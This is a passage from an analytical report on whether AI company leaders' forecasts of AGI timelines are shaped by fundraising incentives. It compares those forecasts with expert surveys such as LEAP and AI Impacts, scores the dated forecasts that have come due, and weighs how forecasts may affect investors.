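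Critics of AI developers can't yet use the argument about learning, because it depends on seventy years of finished projects. No forecast of AGI has come true, although some early dates have passed. A more useful approach is to compare forecasts that funding depends on with forecasts that it doesn't, and railways and roads suggest how. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculate that roads had smaller overruns because American states receive most highway money by formula, while rail projects more often have to win a vote or compete for a grant. If forecasts are worse where money depends on them, that is evidence that self-interest shapes them, through either lies or wishful thinking.

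Officials can correct for over-optimism without deciding whether it is deliberate. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) gives the percentages that planners should add to estimates to offset "optimism bias", including 10 to 200 percent for developing IT systems.

### Earnings forecasts and the risk of getting caught

Managers often forecast their company's profits, and an audited report later shows the true figure. In *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (a 2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2005), Rogers and Stocken used these forecasts to look for deceit. They collected 955 annual forecasts by 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000, and measured how far each forecast exceeded the profit the company later reported.

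A manager whose company is in financial trouble has a reason to promise better results, since investors may otherwise replace him. But he should be careful if investors can easily spot exaggeration. The researchers therefore rated how hard each company's profits were to predict, using signs such as disagreement among analysts and the size of their past errors. Troubled companies were more optimistic than healthy ones when profits were hard to predict, which is when exaggeration is hardest to detect.

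The researchers also looked for cases where managers would benefit from pessimistic forecasts. A company in an industry with few competitors may want to look less profitable to keep new competitors out. These companies gave more pessimistic forecasts than others, again when profits were hard to predict. A cheerful temperament can't explain this result, since the managers' errors served their interests even when that meant being pessimistic.

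The study shows that interests affect forecasts, but it doesn't cleanly separate lying from motivated belief. Uncertainty about profits makes a lie harder to catch, but it also makes it easier for a hopeful manager to fool himself. The researchers also expected managers who had been too optimistic once to be too optimistic again, but found no statistically significant link.

Investors immediately discounted forecasts of good news when the company had an obvious reason to exaggerate, as the wary investor in Wolitzky's model would. They at first took forecasts of bad news at face value, even though those were just as biased, and share prices adjusted over the next thirty trading days. A later study disputes part of this interpretation. It argues that prices react more strongly to bad news because investors suspect that the truth is even worse, according to Accounting Today's *Study finds investors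 distrust negative forecasts*.

Rogers and Stocken explain in a footnote that they left fundraising out of their tests because Frankel, McNichols and Wilson had found in 1995 that managers' forecasts were unbiased when their companies were about to raise capital. This counts against critics who say AI developers forecast short timelines to raise money. Managers were probably careful because investors who lose money after a false forecast can sue. A casual forecast of AGI carries less of that risk, and nobody will publish an audited figure the following year to check it against. Rogers and Stocken also had to leave out forecasts with no number in them, such as "we are bullish", because they couldn't measure the error, and many statements about AGI would have to be left out for the same reason.

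### Forecasters who want to look good

Forecasters with no product to sell and no regulator to influence may also distort their dates. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) developed two theories of how professional forecasters behave when they care about their reputations. Their work is mathematical and has no sample, but it shows what to look for in data.

In one theory, forecasters compete to be the one who got it right. For example, nine out of ten forecasters might say AGI will arrive between 2040 and 2044. The tenth agrees that this is the most likely period and gives it a 30 percent chance. If she says so and is right, she shares the credit with the other nine, so she can expect 3 percent of it on average. She gives 2030 to 2034 only a 10 percent chance, but if she names that period and is right, she gets all the credit, so she can expect 10 percent of it. She therefore does better by naming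 a period she thinks is unlikely. If the other nine had said 2030, the same incentive could push her towards a later date.

In the other theory, forecasters want to seem well informed. If the audience takes them to be honest, they have reason to move their forecasts closer to what everyone already expects, since an unusual forecast is likely to look foolish. So a wish to look good can make forecasts bolder or more timid. The main difficulty in applying the theories is that someone who looks only at the forecasts can find a strategic motive for either. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) combines both motives in a single model and shows how to estimate it from data, so a researcher who uses it must at least say which motive is at work and how strong it is.

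A laboratory experiment partly supports the theory. In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani asked people to report on an uncertain event to evaluators, who then checked the reports against what happened. As the theory predicts, people were more truthful when the event was more uncertain and when the evaluators assumed that everyone told the truth, though two other patterns in the results were unexpected. The arrival of AGI is also uncertain, but evaluators may have to wait decades to check a forecast of it, so forecasters have less reason to fear being proved wrong than the people in the experiment did.

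### A timing test for AI

Nobody appears to have tested Belsunces Gonçalves's claim about funding cycles, although the data are largely public. The closest precedent is *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000), a study of listed companies that were about to sell new shares. These companies published far more about themselves starting six months before the sale, even after the researchers adjusted for business performance. The increase was largest when existing shareholders were also selling. But the companies didn't make more forward-looking statements, which securities law discourages before a sale.

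For AI, a researcher would collect every dated forecast by each leader, with its exact wording and definition of AGI. She would convert each forecast to the year by which the speaker thinks AGI is more likely than not, and set aside those that give no such year, such as "as early as" forecasts. Ideally, the people collecting and converting the forecasts wouldn't know when the funding rounds took place. She would then compare forecasts from the six months before each round with forecasts from other times.

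A test of deliberate over-optimism also needs a control, because news can move everyone's dates at once. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date in a large survey of AI experts moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions. A developer who moved his date earlier that year may only have been responding to the same news. Outsiders' forecasts of the same event from the same months show how much of the change the news explains.

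In an invented example, a founder ordinarily forecasts AGI for 2032, and outsiders forecast it for 2040. In the six months before a funding round, her forecast moves three years earlier, to 2029, and theirs moves two years earlier, to 2038. News therefore explains two of her three years, and the critic would look to the remaining year for evidence of deliberate over-optimism.

The main difficulty is that funding rounds tend to follow technical advances. The founder may have seen a new model in her own laboratory, moved her date forward by a year because of it, and then shown the model to investors, months before the public could use it. In that case she is sincere, and the gap between her and the outsiders widens just before the round anyway. What happens afterwards can help to settle it:

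| Invented example | Founder's date | Outsiders' date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary months | 2032 | 2040 | 8 years |
| Six months before the round | 2029 | 2038 | 9 years |
| After the round, if she exaggerated | 2030 | 2038 | 8 years |
| After the round, if she had early news | 2029 | 2037 | 8 years |

The gap returns to eight years in both cases, so a researcher who tracks only the gap cannot tell them apart. If the founder exaggerated, she goes back to a later date once she has the money, whereas if she had early news, she keeps her date and the outsiders move towards it when the model comes out. The test would miss a founder who lied but remembered her earlier forecast and kept to it.

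The winter of 2024–25 shows how hard it is to tell whether developers make optimistic forecasts because of technical progress or to raise money. In December OpenAI announced o3, a model that did much better than earlier ones at difficult mathematics and programming. In January, as Belsunces Gonçalves notes, Altman said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. In March the company announced a $40 billion funding round. The timing of Altman's statement fits both explanations, since it came shortly after o3 and shortly before the round. Hassabis also shortened his forecast that winter, from perhaps ten years to between three and five. Google DeepMind gets its money from its parent company and was not raising a round, which favours technical progress as the explanation, although Google also has shareholders to impress.

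There may also be too few funding rounds to detect a difference. Suppose a researcher compares thirty forecasts made before funding rounds with thirty made at other times, and forecasts typically vary by about three years for unrelated reasons. She could reliably detect an average shift of a little over two years, but she would need more than 140 forecasts in each group to detect a shift of one year. A company that raises money every six months also has no period away from fundraising to use for comparison.

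The law complicates the test for companies that sell shares to the public. *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* describes American "gun-jumping" rules, which limit what a company may say from when it first considers an offering until the offering is complete. If Amodei said little about AGI before Anthropic's listing, he may have been following his lawyers' advice, so private funding rounds would make a better sample.

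If several founders repeatedly moved their dates earlier before funding rounds and later again afterwards, while outsiders' dates stayed the same, it would be hard to explain the shifts as sincere belief. Finding no such pattern would prove less, because a founder who always says 2029 but believes 2035 would not produce one.

### When the charge can't fail

Some critics interpret a bold forecast as a pitch to investors, a cautious one as an attempt to look responsible, and a warning of disaster as an advertisement for the product's power. Each interpretation may be right in a particular case. But if a critic treats all three as proof of strategic hype, nothing a developer says about AGI could be evidence against the charge.

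If developers make only bold forecasts, cautious forecasts and warnings, it is mathematically impossible for all three to be evidence of deceit. Suppose a liar would make a bold forecast 80 percent of the time and a sincere developer 50 percent of the time. Hearing a bold forecast should then increase suspicion of deceit. But hearing either a cautious forecast or a warning should, on average, reduce it, because sincere developers make those statements 50 percent of the time and liars only 20 percent.

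The theory of deep hype nearly has this problem, since it can explain both near and distant dates. It could still be right, because a shrewd developer would tell different audiences different things. A critic can make the theory testable by predicting in advance what each audience will hear. For example, she might predict that a developer will give investors an earlier date than he gives regulators in the same month. If he gives both the same date, that is some evidence against the theory.

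Defenders of the developers can also make their view impossible to disprove, by taking bold forecasts as a sign of conviction, cautious ones as a sign of honesty and warnings as a sign of conscience. And developers can make their own forecasts impossible to check by saying that they must keep their reasons secret because publishing them would help others build AGI sooner. That explanation may be true, but a developer who was bluffing would give it too.

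One reader commented under *AGI Hype* about people who think AGI is near, believe it could cause human extinction and want others to stop building it. The reader complained that policymakers and funders listen to these people's forecasts but treat their pleas to stop as empty words. Such people can still do things that a fundraiser would be unlikely to do, such as turning down a job at an AI company or betting their own money on a date and a definition that they can't change later.

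## Whether developers forecast earlier than others, and how their forecasts turned out

A developer's forecast can be earlier than other people's forecasts or earlier than AGI's actual arrival. Anyone can compare forecasts today by asking other experts for their dates, but checking a forecast against the outcome is possible only once the forecast date passes or AGI arrives. The two comparisons may give different results, because the other experts can be wrong too.

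### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

The best evidence on how company leaders compare with other experts comes from LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes its 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The Institute puts the same questions to 60 "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and to about 1,400 members of the public. For most questions, it states in advance how it will decide the answer. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

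The prizes use scoring rules under which forecasters can expect to do best by giving the probabilities they believe, but nobody applies such rules to chief executives' interviews. Under the best-known rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance, and says so, can expect a penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 80 percent to sound exciting, her expected penalty rises to 0.3 × 0.2² + 0.7 × 0.8² = 0.46.

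Murphy and colleagues set the panel's forecasts beside public statements by Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, and conclude that the median expert expects much slower progress than the leaders do. They admit that they "cannot directly compare" the two, since the leaders weren't answering LEAP's questions. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert expected white-collar jobs to grow by 2 percent by the end of 2030, compared with 6.8 percent if the recent trend continued. But LEAP's question covers only six occupations, including lawyers, architects and software developers, so a forecast of slower job growth in them is not a forecast of low unemployment.

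For AI in general, LEAP offered three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, the closest to the leaders' forecasts, AI can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, finish years of research in days, weeks or months, and outdo any freelance programmer. Murphy and colleagues first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23 percent chance and the "slow" scenario 28 percent.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises two objections to that question. The first is that even the slow scenario assumes a lot. In it, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person eight hours, and robots load the dishwasher in some homes. Panellists had no slower option, and the label "slow" may have led them to expect more progress than they otherwise would.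 The second objection is that LEAP asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. The two can differ. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 23 percent of the vote probably thinks that she will lose.

A LEAP author replied that panellists only had to pick the "best matching" scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower, and that the question wasn't meant to capture extreme outcomes. The Institute conceded the point about probabilities. In December 2025, after a blogger who writes as titotal took up that point, it changed the report to say that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose "rapid". It made the same correction to its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

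If the scenarios led experts to forecast faster progress, the experts actually expect slower progress than their answers suggest, and the gap between them and the company leaders is wider than LEAP reported. The mistake about probabilities makes the gap harder to measure, because an expert who predicts a 23 percent vote for "rapid" might think the rapid scenario is very unlikely by 2030, or might expect her colleagues to disagree about how fast progress has been.

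In a later round of LEAP, held in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of this problem by asking panellists for a date (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' was 2047.

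The words "assuming that it happens" make these dates sound earlier than they are. An expert who thinks there is a one in five chance of no AGI this century doesn't reach even odds in 2050, but somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it combines medians from two different questions.)

The definition is close to the one Amodei used in January 2025, when he forecast systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. His forecast was more than twenty years earlier than the panel's. In August 2025, Hassabis said "maybe in the next five to 10 years, possibly the lower end", which is fifteen to twenty years earlier than the panel's forecast, and closer to twenty at the lower end of his range.

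### People who work at AI companies

In LEAP, the four groups of experts, one of which was industry staff, rarely differed significantly in their forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared all six pairs of groups on the 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly means more AI progress. Of these 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8 percent) showed a statistically significant difference. At a 5 percent threshold, about 20 would be expected by chance even if all four groups held the same views. The excess may also be due to chance, because the same people answered closely related questions, and chance differences tend to cluster in such cases.

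Industry staff did not forecast noticeably faster progress than academics. Murphy and colleagues say that this "raises questions about popular narratives" in which employees of AI companies are the optimists. It counts against the view that pay and shares explain early forecasts, because employees have those too. It counts equally against the view that selection explains them, because people who expect AGI soon should be more likely to take jobs in the industry as well as to found companies.

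LEAP's industry group is a poor stand-in for the companies in dispute, because only 20 of its 76 members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected AGI eight years earlier than academics do, and the other 56 agreed with the academics, the industry group's average would be only about two years earlier. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 12 years, a standard test would reliably detect a difference between two groups of 76 people only if it were more than five years. LEAP could therefore easily miss a large difference at the leading companies. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between small groups have less statistical power.

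People at the leading laboratories made up 18 percent of those the Institute invited but 8 percent of those who responded. The Institute gave their answers extra weight to compensate, which left its main results unchanged, but this can't correct for any difference in opinion between the laboratory staff who responded and those who declined.

Interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 suggest the opposite. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports that researchers at universities were more sceptical than those at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that AI would set off explosive growth by improving itself. The sample is small, and someone who doubts explosive growth doesn't necessarily expect AGI later. The interviews and LEAP are compatible if the optimism is concentrated at the leading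 laboratories, where LEAP had few respondents.

Outsiders' forecasts aren't fully independent of the developers'. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Experts who thought this likely by 2040 most often cited a January 2025 claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one. If developers' statements lead experts to forecast earlier dates, the gap between the two groups is smaller than it would be if the experts had formed their views independently.

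### AI researchers in general

AI Impacts has been surveying a much larger group about human-level AI since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal. That survey produced the 2047 median for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. In September 2026, AI Impacts published a newer survey from answers given in December 2024. Its median is 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

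| Year of the answers | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

Researchers in general have moved much closer to the developers' view. In 2016 they expected human-level machines in 45 years, and at the end of 2024 they expected them in 18. The gap between company leaders and their field has shrunk from thirty years in 2022 to twelve now, even though the leaders have not changed their forecasts.

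The two columns ought to be nearly the same, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are more than fifty years apart in every edition. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap. Another difference in wording had a large effect. They gave half of the researchers a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. In 2023, answers from the first group implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and answers from the second implied a 50% chance within 34. Depending on which figure is used, developers' forecasts can look typical of their profession or far out of line with it.

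The full distribution of researchers' forecasts is more informative than the median. In 2023 their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. Anthropic's submission to the White House said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as" late 2026 or 2027. That was compatible with what ordinary AI researchers believed, and powerful AI is, if anything, a lower standard than outperforming people at every task. Amodei's "we will have", from two months earlier, was not compatible with the researchers' forecast, because it expressed certainty.

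Portfolio reports that for the newer survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got answers from about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them. It adds that researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than before. This is a defect in a survey of the whole field, but it matters less for finding out what outsiders think. The timing also helps, since the researchers answered just before most of the leaders' best-known forecasts, in early 2025.

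A much smaller survey from October 2026 had very different results. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers online, and 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists. Another 24.3 percent expected it within two years, so nearly half put AGI at least as early as Altman did. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some that the system wasn't trained for. That is much easier than LEAP's test of beating the 90th percentile in every desk job. The sample is also so small that it matters who chose to answer. Of the same researchers, 52.4 percent said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

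### Forecasts that have come due

The leaders' forecasts can be checked against events only if they give a date. The table lists the best-known dated forecasts and their outcomes as of December 2026. Murphy and colleagues quote most of these forecasts.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, December 2024 | "Increasingly likely" that AI will surpass "any single human by the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Missed |
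| Altman, January 2025 | "In 2025, we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" | End of 2025 | Unclear: agents were on sale, but he named no measure |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write "90 percent of the code" in "three to six months" | September 2025 | Missed |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A goal of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure |
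| Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by "2026 or 2027" | End of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than "maybe all humans by 2027/2028" | End of 2028 | Not yet due |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed" in Trump's second term | January 2029 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
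| Musk, August 2025 | "About right" that AI and robots will replace all jobs by 2030 | 2030 | Not yet due |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Not yet due |

Musk's forecast is the most clearly wrong, and that judgment doesn't depend on critics such as Marcus. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts still gave a median of 2050, and even in the Cybernews survey, more than three quarters of the researchers did not say that AGI exists.

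Amodei's forecast about code was wrong about the date, but the share of code written by AI has risen towards the 90 percent he predicted. One LEAP panellist, who took the forecast to mean all coding in the United States, called it "a fantastic dud". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic made that count itself, and it has every reason to use its own product. Even there, the figure it chose to publish eight months after the deadline was below 90 percent. Still, somebody who heard the forecast in March 2025 and assumed it was off by a factor of ten would have been further from the truth than Amodei was, at least about Anthropic.

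In the same sentence, Altman also forecast that agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, would "materially change the output of companies". OpenAI and others did sell agents in 2025, so the first half of his forecast came true in a weak sense. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* (2026), points out that some employers boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again, which counts against a strong reading. But Altman wrote only that "we may see" these changes, so his forecast can't really be proved wrong.

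OpenAI's research intern is the only success in the table, but it was a target that OpenAI could direct its staff towards, and the company also decided what would count as success. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) adds that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. A stricter judge might not have counted the intern as a success. Still, unlike Musk, OpenAI named a month a year ahead and had a system to show when it came.

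Two forecasts failed, one came true and one can't be scored, which is too few to judge any of the leaders who made them. They aren't a random sample either, because people remember bold forecasts and critics collect the ones that failed. A fair score would need every dated forecast that each leader has made, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

Judging forecasts before AGI arrives also biases the record against short timelines. Until then, no forecast of its date can be proved right, and the forecasts with the earliest dates are the first to be proved wrong. A forecast of 2050 can't fail before 2050 unless AGI arrives sooner. If ten people had each named a different year from 2025 to 2034, and AGI came in 2031, a scorecard at the end of 2026 would show two failures and no successes, even though one of the eight remaining forecasts was exactly right.

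### What vague wording does to the score

Scoring a forecast requires knowing what was supposed to happen, by when, and how confident the speaker was. Most of the statements in the table leave out at least one of these.

A forecaster's confidence matters because a single miss doesn't refute a forecast that something is merely likely. If Musk's "increasingly likely" meant 60 percent, his Brier loss for 2025 is 0.36. If it meant 90 percent, the loss is 0.81. An expert who had said 5 percent would have a loss of 0.0025. Musk did badly on either reading, but how badly depends on a probability he never gave. He did give one for 2030, putting the chance that AI will exceed all humans combined by then at "~100%". If that doesn't happen, his loss will be close to the maximum of 1. Altman said AGI would "probably" arrive by January 2029, so a miss would count much less against him.

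The event being forecast is often harder to pin down than the forecaster's confidence, as with Amodei's phrase "almost all humans at almost all things". Marcus has a list of ten things that AGI as good as the best humans ought to be able to do, taken from a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. In July 2026 he counted no more than two that AI could manage. Two months later, when OpenAI released its model Astra, the company's president Greg Brockman hinted that it might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Greek reprint of a Bloomberg article. Both men have a stake in the answer, Marcus because of his bet and Brockman because his company sells the model. They could look at the same systems at the end of 2027 and disagree about whether Amodei was right.

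Altman once said that "ten-person, billion-dollar companies" would appear "pretty soon", which can't be checked because it gives no date. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute turned this into a checkable question for LEAP, asking in what year at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees will each report a value of $10 billion or more, in 2025 dollars. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2032 and a 5 percent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. This condition is harder to meet than Altman's, so the experts' date doesn't contradict him.

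Forecasting questions precise enough for anyone to settle usually concern benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. But a system may do very well on a benchmark without being much use in an office.

### Where the experts were too slow

Experts have often underestimated AI progress on benchmarks. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and specialists in various risks. By mid-2025 it could score 38 of the short-term questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. But the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* says that language models scored well above both groups' predictions on three AI benchmarks,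 including MATH, a set of competition math problems. The superforecasters underestimated progress most, although they had the best forecasting records and no AI company to promote.

LEAP's panel has made similar mistakes. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14 percent of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A few weeks after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent. According to a note beneath the Institute's post, however, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while earlier models had solved one each and three different problems between them, so the advance was real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

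The panel also underestimated how quickly AI would become able to complete longer tasks. The research group METR rates models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. In April and May 2026, the median expert expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

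Near-term forecasts for FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, were very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent and the result was 40.7 percent. The same forecasters were fairly close on several other benchmarks but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

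LEAP's forecast for FrontierMath looks much worse. The median expert expected AI to score 75 percent on Tiers 1 to 3 of the benchmark by the end of 2030, and only 23 percent of experts expected it to reach 90 percent or more. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, after Epoch AI had corrected errors in the problems. Tier 4 is a separate set of harder problems, and models were solving fewer than one in ten of them when the panel answered. The score does not directly answer LEAP's question, but a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems should do at least as well on the easier ones, so AI probably passed the experts' 75 percent about four years early.

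These errors weaken the argument that developers' forecasts must be too early because experts disagree with them. How much is debatable, because AI progresses fastest on benchmarks, partly because developers can aim at them, whereas LEAP's definition of AGI covers every desk job. Experts' forecasts for specific abilities have not always been too late, either. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, such as writing a pop hit or folding laundry, and the researchers expected 15 of them later than the 2016 group had.

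Nobody has asked Amodei, Altman or Musk to forecast the same benchmarks as the panel under the same scoring rule, so there is no direct way to tell whether they would have done better. The experts and the leaders could also both be wrong. If AI meets Amodei's standard in 2035, his forecast will have been eight years too early and the median LEAP expert's fifteen years too late.

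## Whether short timelines bring in investment

Critics who say that short timelines raise money assume that investors hear developers' forecasts, believe them more than they should, and pay more for a stake in AI companies as a result. The last two assumptions are in doubt. An investor who knows why a developer might exaggerate can discount the forecast and pay no more than the company is worth. Another investor might believe the forecast but still base the price they pay only on this year's revenue.

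### What an earlier date is worth

An earlier date for AGI can raise the price investors will pay for a stake in an AI company, because money that comes sooner is worth more today. Suppose a stake will be worth $1,000 when AGI arrives and nothing before then, and an investor wants a return of 15 percent a year. If he expects AGI in twenty years, he can pay $1,000 ÷ 1.15²⁰, or about $61. If a developer persuades him that it is four years away, he can pay $1,000 ÷ 1.15⁴, or about $572. He is equally sure of AGI in both cases, so the price is about nine times higher only because the date is earlier.

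A forecast can raise what an investor will pay for a company even if he thinks it is unlikely to come true. Suppose a company's ordinary business is worth $400 billion, and the company would be worth $5 trillion in today's money if it built AGI soon. An investor who gives that a 5 percent chance values the company at 0.95 × 400 + 0.05 × 5,000 = $630 billion. If the company's forecasts raise his estimate to 10 percent, his valuation rises by over a third, to $860 billion.

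Critics therefore need to show only that a forecast made investors' estimates slightly too high, not that investors are gullible. This makes the charge more plausible but also harder to prove, since nobody can tell from a price of $860 billion whether the buyer's 10 percent estimate was too high.

### How the forecasts reach investors

Most of the forecasts are public, so investors hear them too. Some fundraising material has also contained dates. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was telling investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for rivals to catch. This forecast is about competition and could persuade someone with no opinion about AGI, but it does show a developer using a short timeline to explain why investors should put in money now.

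Critics can also cite an apparent confession by Hassabis. Tech Jacks Solutions' *How to Read AGI Timeline Forecasts as Compliance and Investment Signals*, a post on a technology vendor's website, claims that he admitted in May 2026 that AI executives' timelines are "deliberate policy pressure instruments". It advises investors to read all such forecasts that way and to check whether fundraising follows them.

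The original interview doesn't support this. A week before it, Hassabis had told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments, economists and the public to prepare for AGI. He was explaining his own wording, and the interview contains nothing about investors or why other executives name dates. He also gave a technical reason for his forecast of about 2030, or possibly 2029: he had grown more confident that the industry was on the right path.

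Hassabis told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" before he used the line about the singularity, and that he wanted to be "authentic" about what he thought. A critic can fairly conclude that he chose the line for effect, but he could have done that and still believed the date. Investors were also not the audience he said he wanted to influence.

### Which investors believe them

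In 2026 several AI companies prepared for initial public offerings (IPOs), their first sales of shares to the public. This brought in buyers who know less about the business than venture capitalists do, including retail investors, ordinary people who invest their own savings. "Retail investors will buy the story, not the model," Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in Straight Arrow's *Why AI CEOs are rewriting their workforce predictions ahead of IPOs*. Alan Smeaton, a computer scientist at Dublin City University, told the same outlet that institutions "will look at the figures and financials", while image and branding matter to ordinary investors.

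These are predictions about how people will behave from two well-informed observers, neither of whom measured it. They agree with the laboratory experiments in which buyers believed sellers who had a clear incentive to exaggerate. The predictions also distinguish between types of investors, which matters for the charge. Until 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised most of their money from venture funds and large companies, the investors Smeaton expects to look at the financials.

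Some defenders of the developers treat the funding as evidence that the forecasts are reasonable. Large investors can examine a company's accounts and question its engineers, and they lose a great deal if they are wrong. A project that obviously won't work can get a headline much more easily than it can raise several billion dollars. These defenders therefore argue that a developer that keeps raising money under such scrutiny probably has something of substance.

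The argument has some force against the view that AGI is a fantasy no serious person believes in, but it is weaker support for any particular date. As the 5 percent example showed, an investor can sensibly fund something he expects to fail. He may also be investing in a fast-growing software business and regard AGI as a bonus.

An investor may not need to believe in the business for long. In *The AI Industry Is Running Out of Time*, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes a cynical view that the share offerings let early investors pass years of accumulated risk to the public. He attributes this view to Michael Hartnett, Bank of America's chief strategist. Rolfes also thinks that early investors may be pushing the companies to list so that they can sell their shares. If so, a venture fund could not believe a forecast at all and still pay extra because of it, since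 the fund expects to sell to people who will believe it. Even if the fund had examined the company carefully, its investment would then be evidence of what it thinks of later buyers, and little evidence about AGI.

Wary investors discount what a biased speaker tells them if they have to hold their investment until the outcome is known, but they discount it less if they can sell first. This doesn't mean that the developers are lying. Alberto himself rejects the cynical view and thinks that executives' belief in "superintelligence for 2027" is "actually genuine".

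Altman has also said things that someone trying to inflate share prices would normally avoid. In August 2025 he agreed that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He may have been thinking mainly of his competitors' investors, and OpenAI went on raising money. Still, the remark gave investors a reason to pay less, which counts against the claim that everything he says in public is a pitch.

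### Revenue as the rival explanation

AI companies now have a great deal of revenue, which they didn't when critics first made the charge. In early June 2026, Alberto put Anthropic's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales carried on for a year) at nearly $50 billion and wrote that the company was on track for its first profitable quarter. Reuters, citing one source, reported in August that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

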